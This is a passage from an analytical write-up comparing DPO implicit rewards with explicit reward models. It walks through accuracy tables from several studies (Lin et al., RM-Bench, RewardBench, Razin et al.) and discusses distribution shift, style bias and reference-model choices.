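| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | +2.7 | 62.0 | 65.6 | +3.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | −2.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | −3.6 | 66.3 | 68.3 | +2.0 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | +2.6 | 67.7 | 69.0 | +1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | −2.3 | 62.6 | 64.6 | +2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | +1.6 | 63.2 | 68.1 | +4.9 |
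| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | −0.1 | 66.4 | 69.2 | +2.8 |
| Average | | 76.7 | 76.6 | −0.1 | 63.5 | 66.3 | +2.8 |

On out-of-distribution data, the explicit reward model is more accurate than the implicit reward in all nine comparisons. Its average lead is 3.7 points for Gemma-2B, 1.4 for Gemma-7B and 3.2 for Mistral-7B. The lead is smaller than the variation between seeds only for Gemma-7B trained on Arena, where it is 1.0 point and the standard deviations are 1.4 for the implicit reward and 3.1 for the explicit one.

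Changing the dataset lowers the accuracy of both kinds of reward by much more than the difference between them. The implicit reward loses 13.2 points on average and the explicit reward loses 10.4. The 2.8-point difference is still a fair amount at this level of accuracy, because explicit reward models are 16.3 points better than chance and implicit rewards are 13.5 points better, which is about a sixth less.

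The in-distribution tie averages over sizeable differences in both directions. Explicit reward models lead by an average of 1.7 points after training on UltraFeedback, but trail by 1.2 after training on Arena and by 0.7 after training on HH-RLHF. In four of the nine rows, the implicit reward is ahead in-distribution and behind out-of-distribution, so a developer who chose by validation accuracy would have picked the worse reward for new data. The clearest case is Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, where the implicit reward leads by 3.6 points on held-out HH-RLHF pairs and trails by 2.0 on the other datasets.

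Lin and colleagues also report that the explicit reward model won 52.4% of the in-distribution comparisons and 95.2% of the out-of-distribution ones. These percentages match 11 and 20 wins out of 21, but three models, three training sets and three seeds should give 27 comparisons, and the paper does not explain the difference. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since the averages in the table show the same pattern.

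The accuracy of the implicit rewards also varied more between seeds than that of the explicit reward models. Its standard deviation was larger in all nine in-distribution comparisons and in seven of the nine out-of-distribution ones. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of spread, but the consistent pattern suggests that a single training run is a less reliable guide to achievable accuracy for DPO than for an explicit reward model.

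### Which test sets produce the gap?

For Gemma-2B, Lin and colleagues report accuracy on each test set separately. The table shows the explicit reward model's lead in points, with in-distribution results in brackets.

| Training data | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | WebGPT | Summarisation | Nectar | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | −0.8 | +1.8 | +0.4 | +3.5 | −1.0 | (+1.3) |
| HH-RLHF | +3.8 | (−0.3) | −0.1 | −1.3 | +5.0 | +4.7 |
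| UltraFeedback | (+3.5) | +1.2 | +4.9 | +1.8 | +4.3 | +3.2 |

The implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit one in four of the 15 out-of-distribution comparisons. Lin and colleagues point out two of these, both after training on Arena, where the implicit reward scored 67.0% to 66.2% on UltraFeedback and 68.8% to 67.8% on Nectar. They do not discuss the largest of the four gaps, which came after training on HH-RLHF, when the implicit reward ranked 56.5% of the summary pairs correctly and the explicit one 55.2%.

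They suggest that the implicit reward suffers most when the shift is heavy, and give HH-RLHF to Nectar and HH-RLHF to Arena as examples. The results on summaries don't fit this very well. The two rewards differed little there, although going from conversations with Claude to summaries of Reddit posts looks like a bigger change than going from one set of chats to another. Nectar also takes some of its prompts from HH-RLHF. The differences on summaries may be small because both rewards trained on HH-RLHF were close to guessing there, which leaves little room for one to beat the other. Their suggestion is hard to test without a measure of how far apart two datasets are.

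The choice of training data can matter more than the type of reward. On Arena pairs, the explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 74.4%, slightly above the one trained on Arena itself (74.1%), while the one trained on HH-RLHF scored 67.4%. The seven-point difference between the UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF models is larger than any difference between reward types in the table.

The separate scores also don't match the averages reported for the same model. They imply an out-of-distribution lead of 2.1 points for Gemma-2B, compared with 3.7 in the main results. For training on Arena, they imply a lead of 0.8 points, compared with 3.0. The separate scores have no standard deviations and may come from different runs, so an exception of about one point on a single test set is weak evidence that the implicit reward is better there.

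### Prompt shift and response shift tested separately

Since a new dataset changes several things at once, Lin and colleagues ran two further tests with Gemma-2B, each meant to change only one.

One test applied reward models trained on Reddit summaries to news summaries (prompt shift). The other kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used new responses from Llama 3 8B (response shift). Some of these responses came from the standard instruction-tuned model, and others came from a version that had gone through several rounds of DPO.

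The explicit reward model was more accurate under both shifts, so either kind of shift can be enough to create a gap, at least for a two-billion-parameter model. The size of each gap is uncertain because Lin and colleagues show the results only as bars without numerical values.

The response-shift test is better controlled than the prompt-shift test because the prompts and the labeller stay the same. In the prompt-shift test, the responses change along with the prompts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) examined the same summarisation data and found 47 different pairings of summary-writing models in the Reddit training data, but only seven in the news data. News articles are also longer. An article with its summary takes up to about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 640 for a Reddit post.

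The explicit reward models that Huang and colleagues trained were almost as accurate on news as on Reddit. At three model sizes, accuracy was 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% on the Reddit validation pairs and 62.7%, 66.5% and 68.6% on the news pairs. An explicit reward model's accuracy doesn't have to drop much on unfamiliar prompts, though the Reddit validation pairs were also partly out-of-distribution. Huang and colleagues don't report comparable figures for implicit rewards on news.

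Response shift is more relevant than the other kind to repeated rounds of training. Lin and colleagues found that explicit rewards also produced a better chatbot in that setting.

### Results on RewardBench

Lin and colleagues also tested their Gemma-2B models on four sections of RewardBench. The implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit reward model after training on one dataset and less accurate after training on the other two.

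| Training data | Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Implicit | 95.8 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 73.6 | 60.1 |
| Arena | Explicit | 89.6 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 62.0 | 56.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Implicit | 65.6 | 47.7 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Explicit | 89.3 | 40.4 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 68.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Implicit | 93.8 | 39.1 | 50.5 | 71.7 | 63.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Explicit | 95.8 | 46.6 | 52.4 | 83.0 | 69.4 |

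Most of the implicit reward's 3.8-point average lead in the Arena result comes from the Reasoning section, where it leads by 11.6 points, which adds 2.9 points to the average. Lin and colleagues call the Arena result surprising and suggest that it may arise because two of the four sections are about chat. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model leads on Reasoning by 11.2 points instead. None of the three training sets was chosen to teach reasoning, and the maths pairs in this section may reward a preference for a certain style of solution, so the swing could reflect which style each reward picked up from its training data. Lin and colleagues say the reasoning results need further study.

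When both models are trained on HH-RLHF, most of the difference again comes from one section, Chat, which is the easiest. The explicit reward model leads by 23.7 points there, which accounts for 5.9 points of its 6.9-point lead in the overall average. Its lead averages only 1.3 points over the other three sections.

The two kinds of reward may not have been tested on the same pairs. RewardBench's Safety section has 740 pairs, and the explicit scores before rounding (37.70%, 74.05% and 52.43%) correspond to 279, 548 and 388 correct out of 740. The three implicit scores are exactly 64, 131 and 97 out of 192, and no whole number out of 740 gives any of them. The implicit Chat scores fit 96 pairs, while the full section has 358. Apparently the DPO models were scored on only part of the benchmark. If that part was not a random selection, even the 23.7-point gap on Chat could come partly from a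 different mix of pairs. The RewardBench figures are therefore the weakest evidence in the paper, whichever reward scores higher.

The paper's abstract gives a mean drop of 3% and a maximum of 7% across "five out-of-distribution settings". The mean matches the 2.8 points in the main results, but the largest lead on any single dataset other than the training one is 5.0 points, for training on HH-RLHF and testing on Nectar. The maximum may come from RewardBench, where the 6.9-point difference is the only printed one that rounds to 7. It could also come from the prompt-shift or response-shift test, since the three training sets and those two tests would make up five settings. Either way, a developer should usually expect to lose less than 7 points.

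### Was the comparison fair to DPO?

Poor settings are unlikely to explain DPO's lower accuracy for Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback. In the published search, the explicit reward model scored between 80.0% and 81.4% on held-out pairs across six combinations of learning rate and number of training passes. The implicit reward scored between 78.1% and 80.5% across 12 combinations that also varied β, and its best run beat only the worst explicit run.

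Poor tuning is harder to rule out as the cause of the gap on the other datasets, because Lin and colleagues didn't search for settings there. In the search they did run, DPO's accuracy varied by 2.4 points, nearly the size of the out-of-distribution gap, while the explicit reward model's varied by 1.4. However, the implicit reward did slightly better than the explicit one in-distribution on both Arena and HH-RLHF, which would be unexpected if DPO were badly tuned.

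DPO settings with similar in-distribution accuracy may still differ in how well they generalise, and this is harder to rule out. The chosen DPO setting used two passes over the data, while the explicit reward model used one. A second pass gives a model more chance to fit quirks of the training pairs, which could help on held-out pairs from the same source and hurt elsewhere. DPO with a single pass and a higher learning rate reached 80.0% in-distribution accuracy, only half a point below the chosen setting. Testing that version on the five datasets from other sources would have shown whether the extra pass mattered, but the paper reports only in-distribution accuracy for the alternatives.

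Using identical settings for both kinds of reward would not obviously be fairer, because the same learning rate may suit one and not the other. DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to change a score, while an explicit reward model can change its score largely through its output layer. Most developers would also choose settings by in-distribution accuracy, since they seldom have labelled examples of the data that a reward model will later score.

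The study covers a narrow range of models and tasks. No model has more than seven billion parameters. It is unclear whether the gap shrinks with model size, because it is smaller for Gemma-7B than for Gemma-2B, but almost as large for Mistral-7B as for Gemma-2B. The training data are English chat, instructions and summaries, with no dedicated test of code or mathematics outside RewardBench. Lin and colleagues list these limits, and add that nobody outside the companies that built the base models knows what text they were pre-trained on. "Out-of-distribution" here means different from the preference pairs, and the base model may have been trained on similar text.

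### Other matched comparisons

Huang and colleagues published a smaller matched comparison in March 2024, while trying to reproduce OpenAI's early work on summarisation. They trained both kinds of reward on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and four random seeds. They used the same learning rate and batch size for both, and trained each for a single pass over the data with the pairs in the same order. DPO's β was 0.05.

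The implicit reward had lower validation accuracy than the explicit reward model at all three sizes, and Huang and colleagues say this held across seeds. They plot the implicit accuracies but don't give figures. Although the comparison is nominally in-distribution because the validation pairs come from the same dataset, they include 241 different pairings of summary-writing models, compared with 47 in training, so many of the responses come from models absent from the training data. The comparison is therefore closer to a test of response shift, and its result agrees with what Lin and colleagues found.

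The two studies have opposite weaknesses. Huang and colleagues used identical settings and did not tune DPO separately, so they may have trained it for too few passes by using only one. In the search on UltraFeedback, DPO's worst result came from one pass at a low learning rate (78.1%), and a second pass at the same settings produced its best (80.5%). Lin and colleagues tuned each kind of reward separately, so the settings could differ. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both studies, so neither unequal settings nor a lack of tuning is likely to fully explain its advantage.

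*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines experimentally what happens when preference pairs are scarce, starting from a theoretical argument. In this argument, each response has d measurable features, but the true reward depends on only k of them. With n training pairs, an explicit reward model can reduce its error to roughly k·log(d)/n, provided its training method looks for solutions that use few features. In the paper's example, DPO's error cannot fall faster than d/n, which is much larger when k is small.

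The difference arises because DPO has to spread the reward over the tokens of a response. The right probability for an early token depends on how good the finished response would probably be if the reference model continued from that point. That expectation depends on the reference model's token probabilities as well as the reward, so it can involve many features even when the reward involves few. The proof covers only two-token responses, and explicit reward models are not usually trained to find solutions with few features. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect a gap but doesn't estimate its size.

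Shi and colleagues trained a DPO implicit reward and an explicit reward model from GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. One set of labels marked the better response and another marked the safer one. With three seeds, the explicit reward model pulled ahead on both sets of labels as the number of pairs fell. GPT-2 Large is small and old by current standards, and Shi and colleagues say they did not tune the settings extensively.

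Scarce data does not explain the pattern across Lin's three training sets. The implicit reward beat the explicit reward model in-distribution by an average of 1.2 points after training on Arena, the smallest set by far, and lost by 1.7 after training on UltraFeedback, which is many times larger. If the implicit reward simply needed more pairs, it should have done worst after training on Arena. The datasets differ in other ways, so this doesn't refute the theory. But even Arena has more than twice as many pairs as the largest set that Shi and colleagues used, so the advantage they found for explicit reward models may matter mainly below that size.

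Razin and colleagues, including Yong Lin, later found that explicit reward models often do better in-distribution as well, which casts some doubt on the earlier tie. *RM-Bench* (2024) challenges the finding that explicit reward models do better out-of-distribution. DPO models scored higher on this benchmark than explicit reward models trained on the same preference datasets.

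## Why do DPO models come out ahead on RM-Bench?

In the matched comparison in *RM-Bench*, the implicit reward ranked more pairs correctly than the explicit reward model after training on each of four preference datasets, by an average of 3.8 points. Lin and colleagues had found the reverse on unfamiliar pairs. The RM-Bench team attributes DPO's advantage to the reference model. Their results show that DPO scores depend heavily on the reference model, but not that the reference model explains the lead.

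### How RM-Bench works

In many benchmarks the chosen response comes from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, so a reward model can do well just by recognising the strong model's style. The RM-Bench team wanted pairs in which both responses read as if the same writer wrote them but one is wrong, so they used GPT-4o to write nearly all the responses.

| Domain | Prompts | Chosen response | Rejected response |
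|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | Correct answer to a factual question | The answer with a factual error inserted |
| Maths | 529 | Solution with the right result | Another attempt, with a wrong result |
| Code | 228 | Program that passes its tests | Another attempt, which fails them |
| Safety, harmless requests | 157 | Helpful reply | Refusal, from GPT-4o under orders to be over-cautious |
| Safety, harmful requests | 284 | Refusal | Harmful answer from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B |

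To get the factual errors, the team showed GPT-4o 23 examples of corrupted sentences and asked it to write another, and people then checked the results. The harmful requests, which are about a fifth of the prompts, don't follow the one-writer rule.

Every response comes in three styles. GPT-4o's usual answer is detailed and formatted in Markdown, with headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o also produced a detailed version without the formatting and a concise summary. Correct Chat answers average 423 tokens in Markdown, 351 in plain detail and 40 in the concise version. With three versions of each response, every prompt gives nine comparisons:

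| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The wrong response has the more elaborate style in a hard comparison, and the right response does in an easy one. A reward model that judged only style and gave more elaborate responses higher scores would be 100% accurate on easy comparisons, 0% on hard ones and about 50% on normal ones, for an average of 50%. A model whose scores didn't depend on style would be about equally accurate on all three.

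The paper's example concerns Schrödinger's cat, which illustrates quantum superposition. An explicit reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave a correct one-sentence answer 4.48, just above the 4.47 it gave a copy with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". It gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66, so a few extra words were enough to rank a false answer above the correct one.

The overall score averages the four domains equally, which means that one Chat prompt counts for about as much as four Maths prompts.

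### The matched comparison

RM-Bench used models from Tulu 2.5, a series in which Ai2 trained DPO models and explicit reward models on the same preference datasets.

| Average accuracy (%) | HH-RLHF | StackExchange | Nectar | Chatbot Arena | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 62.1 | 59.9 | 58.8 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Explicit reward model | 60.1 | 56.9 | 54.1 | 52.2 | 55.8 |
| Implicit lead | +2.0 | +3.0 | +4.7 | +5.3 | +3.8 |
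| Implicit, reference-free | 54.4 | 53.6 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 50.1 |

Neither kind of reward did well here, given that the best explicit reward models on RM-Bench's public ranking reach about 70%. The implicit reward's scores also varied less with the training data, spanning 4.6 points across the four datasets compared with 7.9 for the explicit reward models, and its lead was largest on the dataset where the explicit reward model scored lowest.

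The paper reports one score per model, with no repeat runs or standard deviations. The choice of test prompts also adds some noise. By a rough calculation, each score has a standard error of about 0.5 points if a prompt's nine comparisons are independent, and about 1.6 points if they all succeed or fail together. The true value is presumably in between. The two-point lead after training on HH-RLHF could therefore be chance, but the 5.3-point lead after training on Chatbot Arena is less likely to be. All four comparisons use the same test prompts, so they aren't independent evidence.

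The DPO models and explicit reward models seem to share a starting point. The model card for Ai2's *tulu-v2.5-dpo-13b-hh-rlhf-60k* gives its base model as tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. RM-Bench used that same model as the reference, which was probably the right choice. The explicit counterpart, Ai2's *tulu-v2.5-13b-hh-rlhf-60k-rm*, is the same size, and its listed training sets include the Tulu 2 instruction data, which suggests that it also started from tulu-2-13b.

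It is less clear that the DPO models and explicit reward models were trained on equal amounts of data. The RM-Bench team gives a figure of 60,000 examples from each dataset for the explicit models, but only when describing a separate experiment that used them to train chat models. Ai2's *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 DPO 13B* describes a DPO model trained on a random 60,000 examples from Nectar, which would match. For HH-RLHF, however, Ai2 also released *tulu-v2.5-dpo-13b-hh-rlhf*, whose name lacks the "60k" label, and the main text of RM-Bench does not identify the DPO models it tested. If the team used this one, the implicit reward may have had more pairs to learn from, and the HH-RLHF lead is small enough for that to matter. The 60,000 figure is also doubtful for Chatbot Arena, since the version Lin and colleagues used had only 22,000 pairs, though a shortage there would presumably have affected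 both kinds of reward.

### What subtracting the reference model does

Reference-free scoring mostly measures how likely a response was before DPO, which favours short and common text. On RM-Bench, this can outweigh the effect of DPO training. Suppose the DPO-trained model and its reference model both give each token a log-probability of about −1. A 40-token answer then scores about −40 and a 351-token answer about −351, a difference of 311 in favour of the short one. DPO may have moved the two answers apart by a few units, too little to change their order. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes nearly all of the 311, because the reference model's scores for the two answers differ by about the same amount.

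This probably explains why the reference-free scores on RM-Bench are so close to chance. A score that always favoured the shorter text would get nearly every hard comparison right and nearly every easy one wrong, averaging 50% whatever the model had learned about correctness. Length can't be the only cause, though, because the Nectar model falls to 44.6%, well below chance. Separate accuracies for easy, normal and hard comparisons would settle this, but the paper gives only the averages for these models.

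Lambert and colleagues ran a similar test on RewardBench, measuring how much accuracy changed when they dropped the reference model. Their table lists 14 DPO models, though its caption mentions ten. The first four columns of figures show the change in each section, and the last three cover the overall average.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | With reference | Reference-free | Overall change |
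|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 | 82.2 | 64.2 | −18.0 |
| tulu-2-dpo-13b | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 | 78.8 | 62.9 | −15.9 |
| zephyr-7b-alpha | −10.9 | −10.5 | −31.0 | +0.6 | 78.6 | 65.6 | −13.0 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 | 78.0 | 62.5 | −15.6 |
| tulu-2-dpo-7b | −12.0 | −20.9 | −32.1 | +5.7 | 76.1 | 61.3 | −14.8 |
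| zephyr-7b-beta | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 | 75.4 | 64.5 | −10.9 |
| stablelm-zephyr-3b | −1.7 | −22.0 | −34.0 | +3.4 | 74.9 | 61.4 | −13.6 |
| Matter-0.1-7B-DPO-preview | −5.9 | −23.3 | −23.1 | 0.0 | 72.7 | 59.6 | −13.1 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | +25.1 | −30.7 | −26.8 | −0.2 | 72.2 | 64.1 | −8.1 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | +30.7 | −29.1 | −30.6 | +2.5 | 72.0 | 65.3 | −6.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 | 71.3 | 66.8 | −4.5 |
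| zephyr-7b-gemma | −11.5 | −15.9 | −9.8 | +5.4 | 70.4 | 62.4 | −7.9 |
| stablelm-2-zephyr-1.6b | −16.2 | −9.7 | −16.9 | +3.1 | 70.2 | 60.2 | −10.0 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | −6.1 | −13.7 | −25.3 | +6.1 | 69.7 | 60.0 | −9.8 |

Every model scored lower overall without the reference model, by 11.6 points on average. Removing it also changed the ranking a lot. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, for example, went from eleventh of the 14 models to first. The reference-free scores all lie between 59.6 and 66.8. These results make sense if reference-free scoring mostly measures what the starting models had in common.

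The loss in accuracy is concentrated in Safety (28.3 points on average) and Chat Hard (20.8 points), but accuracy on Reasoning rose by 3.2 points on average. Many of the Reasoning code pairs differ by only one or two tokens, so length hardly matters, and a competent language model probably assigns the buggy version a lower likelihood even before preference training. On such pairs, subtracting the reference model removes useful knowledge along with the bias.

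### Does the reference model explain the lead?

The RM-Bench team suggests that DPO models beat explicit reward models because of the reference model, and points to the drop in accuracy without it, from 59.6% to 50.1%. But the same drop could have occurred even if the explicit reward models had been ahead at, say, 65%. DPO trains the log-ratio to rank the pairs, and removing the reference model at test time replaces the log-ratio with a quantity that was not trained to rank them. The drop therefore does not show that the reference model explains the DPO models' lead.

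Lin and colleagues also subtracted the correct reference model, but their implicit rewards were less accurate than the explicit ones in all nine averages over unfamiliar datasets. Using the correct reference is therefore not enough to make DPO's implicit rewards more accurate.

A weak pattern supports the explanation. Dropping the reference model lowers the score most after training on Nectar (14.2 points) and Chatbot Arena (9.7 points), the two datasets where the implicit reward leads by most. But there are only four datasets, and the explicit reward models were also weakest on those two, so I would not conclude much from it.

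A better test would also change the training. It could compare DPO with an implicit reward trained without a reference model from the start, or give the explicit reward model a comparable correction, such as subtracting the part of its score that can be predicted from a response's length and formatting. RM-Bench does not include either test.

### Missing and mistaken reference models

DPO scores depend so much on the reference model that a mistake in choosing it can look like a fault of DPO. Lambert and colleagues cite Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models as releases that mention DPO without naming the model that training started from, so anyone who evaluates them has to guess which reference model to use.

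A wrong guess about the Qwen models' reference model would explain why all three gained between 25 and 36 points on Chat without it, while the other 11 models lost accuracy there. But the same three lost about 30 points each on Chat Hard without it, so even a doubtful reference model helped with some pairs.

A subtler mistake is to go back one step too far. Developers commonly fine-tune a pretrained model on instructions and then apply DPO to the result, which makes the instruction-tuned model the correct reference. Subtracting the pretrained model gives

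log(π/π_pretrained) = log(π/π_tuned) + log(π_tuned/π_pretrained).

The first term is the implicit reward, up to the factor β. The second measures what instruction tuning changed, which is unrelated to the preference pairs. Ai2's evaluation script for RewardBench lets the user choose the reference model. Its examples pair two StableLM Zephyr chat models with pretrained StableLM models. If Stability AI tuned the chat models on instructions before DPO, their scores include this second term. The larger chat model still averaged 74.9 on RewardBench, so the error does not necessarily ruin accuracy.

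Some evaluations use reference-free scoring when they lack a reference model. RM-Bench's stated rule is to set the reference probability to 1 for every response, which makes its logarithm 0, so nothing is subtracted. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of how robust reward models are to changes in wording and format, adopts the same rule. Neither paper's main results show which DPO models, if any, were scored this way. Judging by the RewardBench table, reference-free scoring could lower a model's score by 4 to 18 points, and readers couldn't tell that the scoring method was responsible.

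### DPO models can be as biased by style as any other

The two DPO models in the top 20 of RM-Bench's public ranking behave in opposite ways. If implicit rewards beat explicit ones by being less swayed by style, we would expect both models to do well on hard comparisons.

| Model | Reward | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
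| Nemotron-340B-Reward | Explicit | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Implicit | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| tulu-2-dpo-13b | Implicit | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 63.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 63.5 |
| tulu-v2.5-70b-uf-rm | Explicit | 78.3 | 64.8 | 45.4 | 62.8 |

Explicit reward models take the first 13 places, and the two DPO models come 14th and 15th. When both responses have the same style, SOLAR, tulu-2-dpo-13b and RM-Mistral-7B are within a point of one another. When the styles differ, tulu-2-dpo-13b scores 49 points lower on hard comparisons than on easy ones, almost as large a drop as RM-Mistral-7B's. SOLAR has the highest hard accuracy in the top 20, but it scores 12 points lower on easy comparisons than on hard ones, which suggests a mild preference for plain, short answers.

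SOLAR's preference for short answers may come from its training. It could also come from a missing or poorly matched reference model, because short answers keep an advantage when the reference log-probabilities are not fully subtracted. The main text of RM-Bench does not name the reference model used for SOLAR, so SOLAR's 69.4% is poor evidence that DPO teaches a model to ignore style.

Zang and colleagues found a different contrast between the same two models. They took RM-Bench's Chat pairs, changed the prompts or the responses in ten ways, and measured how far each reward model's confidence in the correct response fell. They defined effect size as the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls. For SOLAR it was 0.77 when the responses became longer and 0.91 when they gained Markdown, the largest values for those changes among 26 models. For tulu-2-dpo-13b both values were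 below 0.1, and none of the ten changes caused a statistically significant fall. So tulu-2-dpo-13b can keep its confidence in the correct response when both responses become more elaborate, even though it often picks the wrong response when only the wrong one is elaborate.

### Why do the matched studies disagree?

RM-Bench's labels concern correctness and safety, while the datasets in Lin and colleagues' main test record which response a person or GPT-4 preferred. DPO models did much worse on RewardBench's older preference datasets than on its other sections, so implicit rewards may be relatively better at detecting errors than at predicting preferences. Lin and colleagues' RewardBench results only partly support this, because the explicit reward model scored higher after training on two of the three datasets.

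DPO models may also have an advantage when the two responses are nearly identical, but few RM-Bench pairs are. The implicit reward adds up a contribution from every token, so it might change noticeably with a single wrong word, even if that word barely alters the hidden representation an explicit reward model relies on. In RM-Bench, the concise answers about Schrödinger's cat differ by one word, but the detailed versions differ in phrasing throughout, and the maths and code pairs are separate attempts at a problem. RewardBench's code pairs fit this idea better, and there the explicit RM-Mistral-7B beat the DPO model stablelm-2-12b-chat in all six languages. Those two models had different training, so the idea remains untested.

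Style bias in the explicit reward models could produce a lead of this size by itself. For example, two reward models might both get 60% of normal comparisons right. If one ignores style, it averages 60%. If the other picks by style whenever the styles differ, it scores 100% on easy comparisons and 0% on hard ones, and averages 53%. A milder bias would give a gap of three or four points even if both models judged content equally well. However, the available Tulu results suggest more style bias in the DPO model. The explicit tulu-v2.5-70b-uf-rm loses 33 points between easy and hard comparisons, compared with 49 for tulu-2-dpo-13b, though the explicit model is also more than five times as large.

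Model size might also matter, since the Tulu models have 13 billion parameters and Lin's largest had seven billion, but neither study varied size enough to tell. It is also unclear whether the result extends beyond this one family, because in a later Tulu generation the explicit reward model beat the DPO model by 7.3 points on RMGAP.

Both studies trained on HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and in both the implicit reward did better relative to the explicit one after training on Arena. On RM-Bench, it led by 5.3 points after Arena and 2.0 after HH-RLHF. In Lin's tests on unfamiliar datasets, it trailed by an average of 2.0 points after Arena and 3.8 after HH-RLHF. The training data may therefore account for some of the variation within each study, but the implicit reward led in one study and trailed in the other after training on the same datasets, so the disagreement must come from the test pairs,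 the models, the training settings or chance. Ai2 has released Tulu 2.5 models of both kinds. Scoring them separately on easy, normal and hard comparisons would show whether the implicit reward's lead comes from judging content or from favoring different styles.

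## Which changes in the data hurt the implicit reward more?

Razin and colleagues separately tested token-level shifts, which change the wording or language of the responses but keep their meaning, and domain shifts, which change the subject matter, for example from chat to code. They conclude that the implicit reward is less robust than the explicit reward model to token-level shifts, but does as well or better under domain shifts.

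The implicit reward scored lower than the explicit reward model on reworded responses. In the chat experiments, however, it was about as far behind on the original wording, so rewording may not have caused the gap there. Its advantage under domain shift comes from two test sets, and one of them is a poor test of mathematical judgement.

### Agreeing in different words

In the simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts from the public Persona dataset that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, labelled as chosen, and four that disagree, labelled as rejected. They trained both kinds of reward on 80 prompts, then tested them on those prompts and 40 new ones, with both the original responses and paraphrases of them.

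| | Chosen (agrees) | Rejected (disagrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "A truthful reply is yes" (or "sure") | "Considering the statement, I say no" (or "never") |
| Original | "In my view, the answer is yes" (or "sure") | "My judgement: no" (or "never") |
| Paraphrase | "My response would be certainly" (or "absolutely") | "I lean toward not really" (or "nope") |

Both kinds of reward ranked all the original pairs correctly, on both training prompts and new ones. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward model ranked 100% of pairs correctly, while the implicit reward ranked only 2.2% correctly on the training prompts and 1.9% on the new ones. These figures are averages over four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three random seeds. Changing the learning rate or β made little difference.

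A reward that had learned nothing relevant to the paraphrases would score about 50%, but the implicit reward scored 2%, which means it almost always ranked disagreement first. The choice of phrases may explain this, because half of the rejected training responses start with "My", and so do both chosen paraphrases. DPO lowers the probability of "My" as an opening word, which reduces the implicit reward of any response that starts with it.

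Razin and colleagues do not discuss this overlap, but it fits their view that the implicit reward depends heavily on particular tokens. The explicit reward model trained on the same phrases and still ranked the paraphrases correctly. Because of the overlap, the 2% figure may depend on a handful of phrases, and agreeing paraphrases that began with "In" might have scored far higher.

### Six models, two training sets

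The larger experiment used real preference data and six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward from each model with three seeds, which gives 18 comparisons on every test set. They did this once on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback and once on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contains correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems.

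Each of the seven test sets has 200 pairs. Three of them are versions of the UltraFeedback test pairs in which GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The prompts stayed in English. For the paraphrases, GPT-4.1 was told to keep the meaning but reuse as few of the original words as possible. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 valid, and an automatic check flagged 9 of the 400 as doubtful. Paraphrasing errors are therefore too rare to explain a large loss of accuracy.

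The table shows average accuracy in per cent. A positive lead means that the explicit reward model did better.

| Training data | Test set | Type of shift | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | In-distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 | +10.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased | Token-level | 68.7 | 57.9 | +10.8 |
| UltraFeedback | French | Token-level | 64.5 | 61.6 | +2.9 |
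| UltraFeedback | Spanish | Token-level | 66.2 | 61.2 | +5.0 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | Domain | 51.3 | 73.7 | −22.4 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4 | 59.3 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4 | 83.0 | −7.6 |
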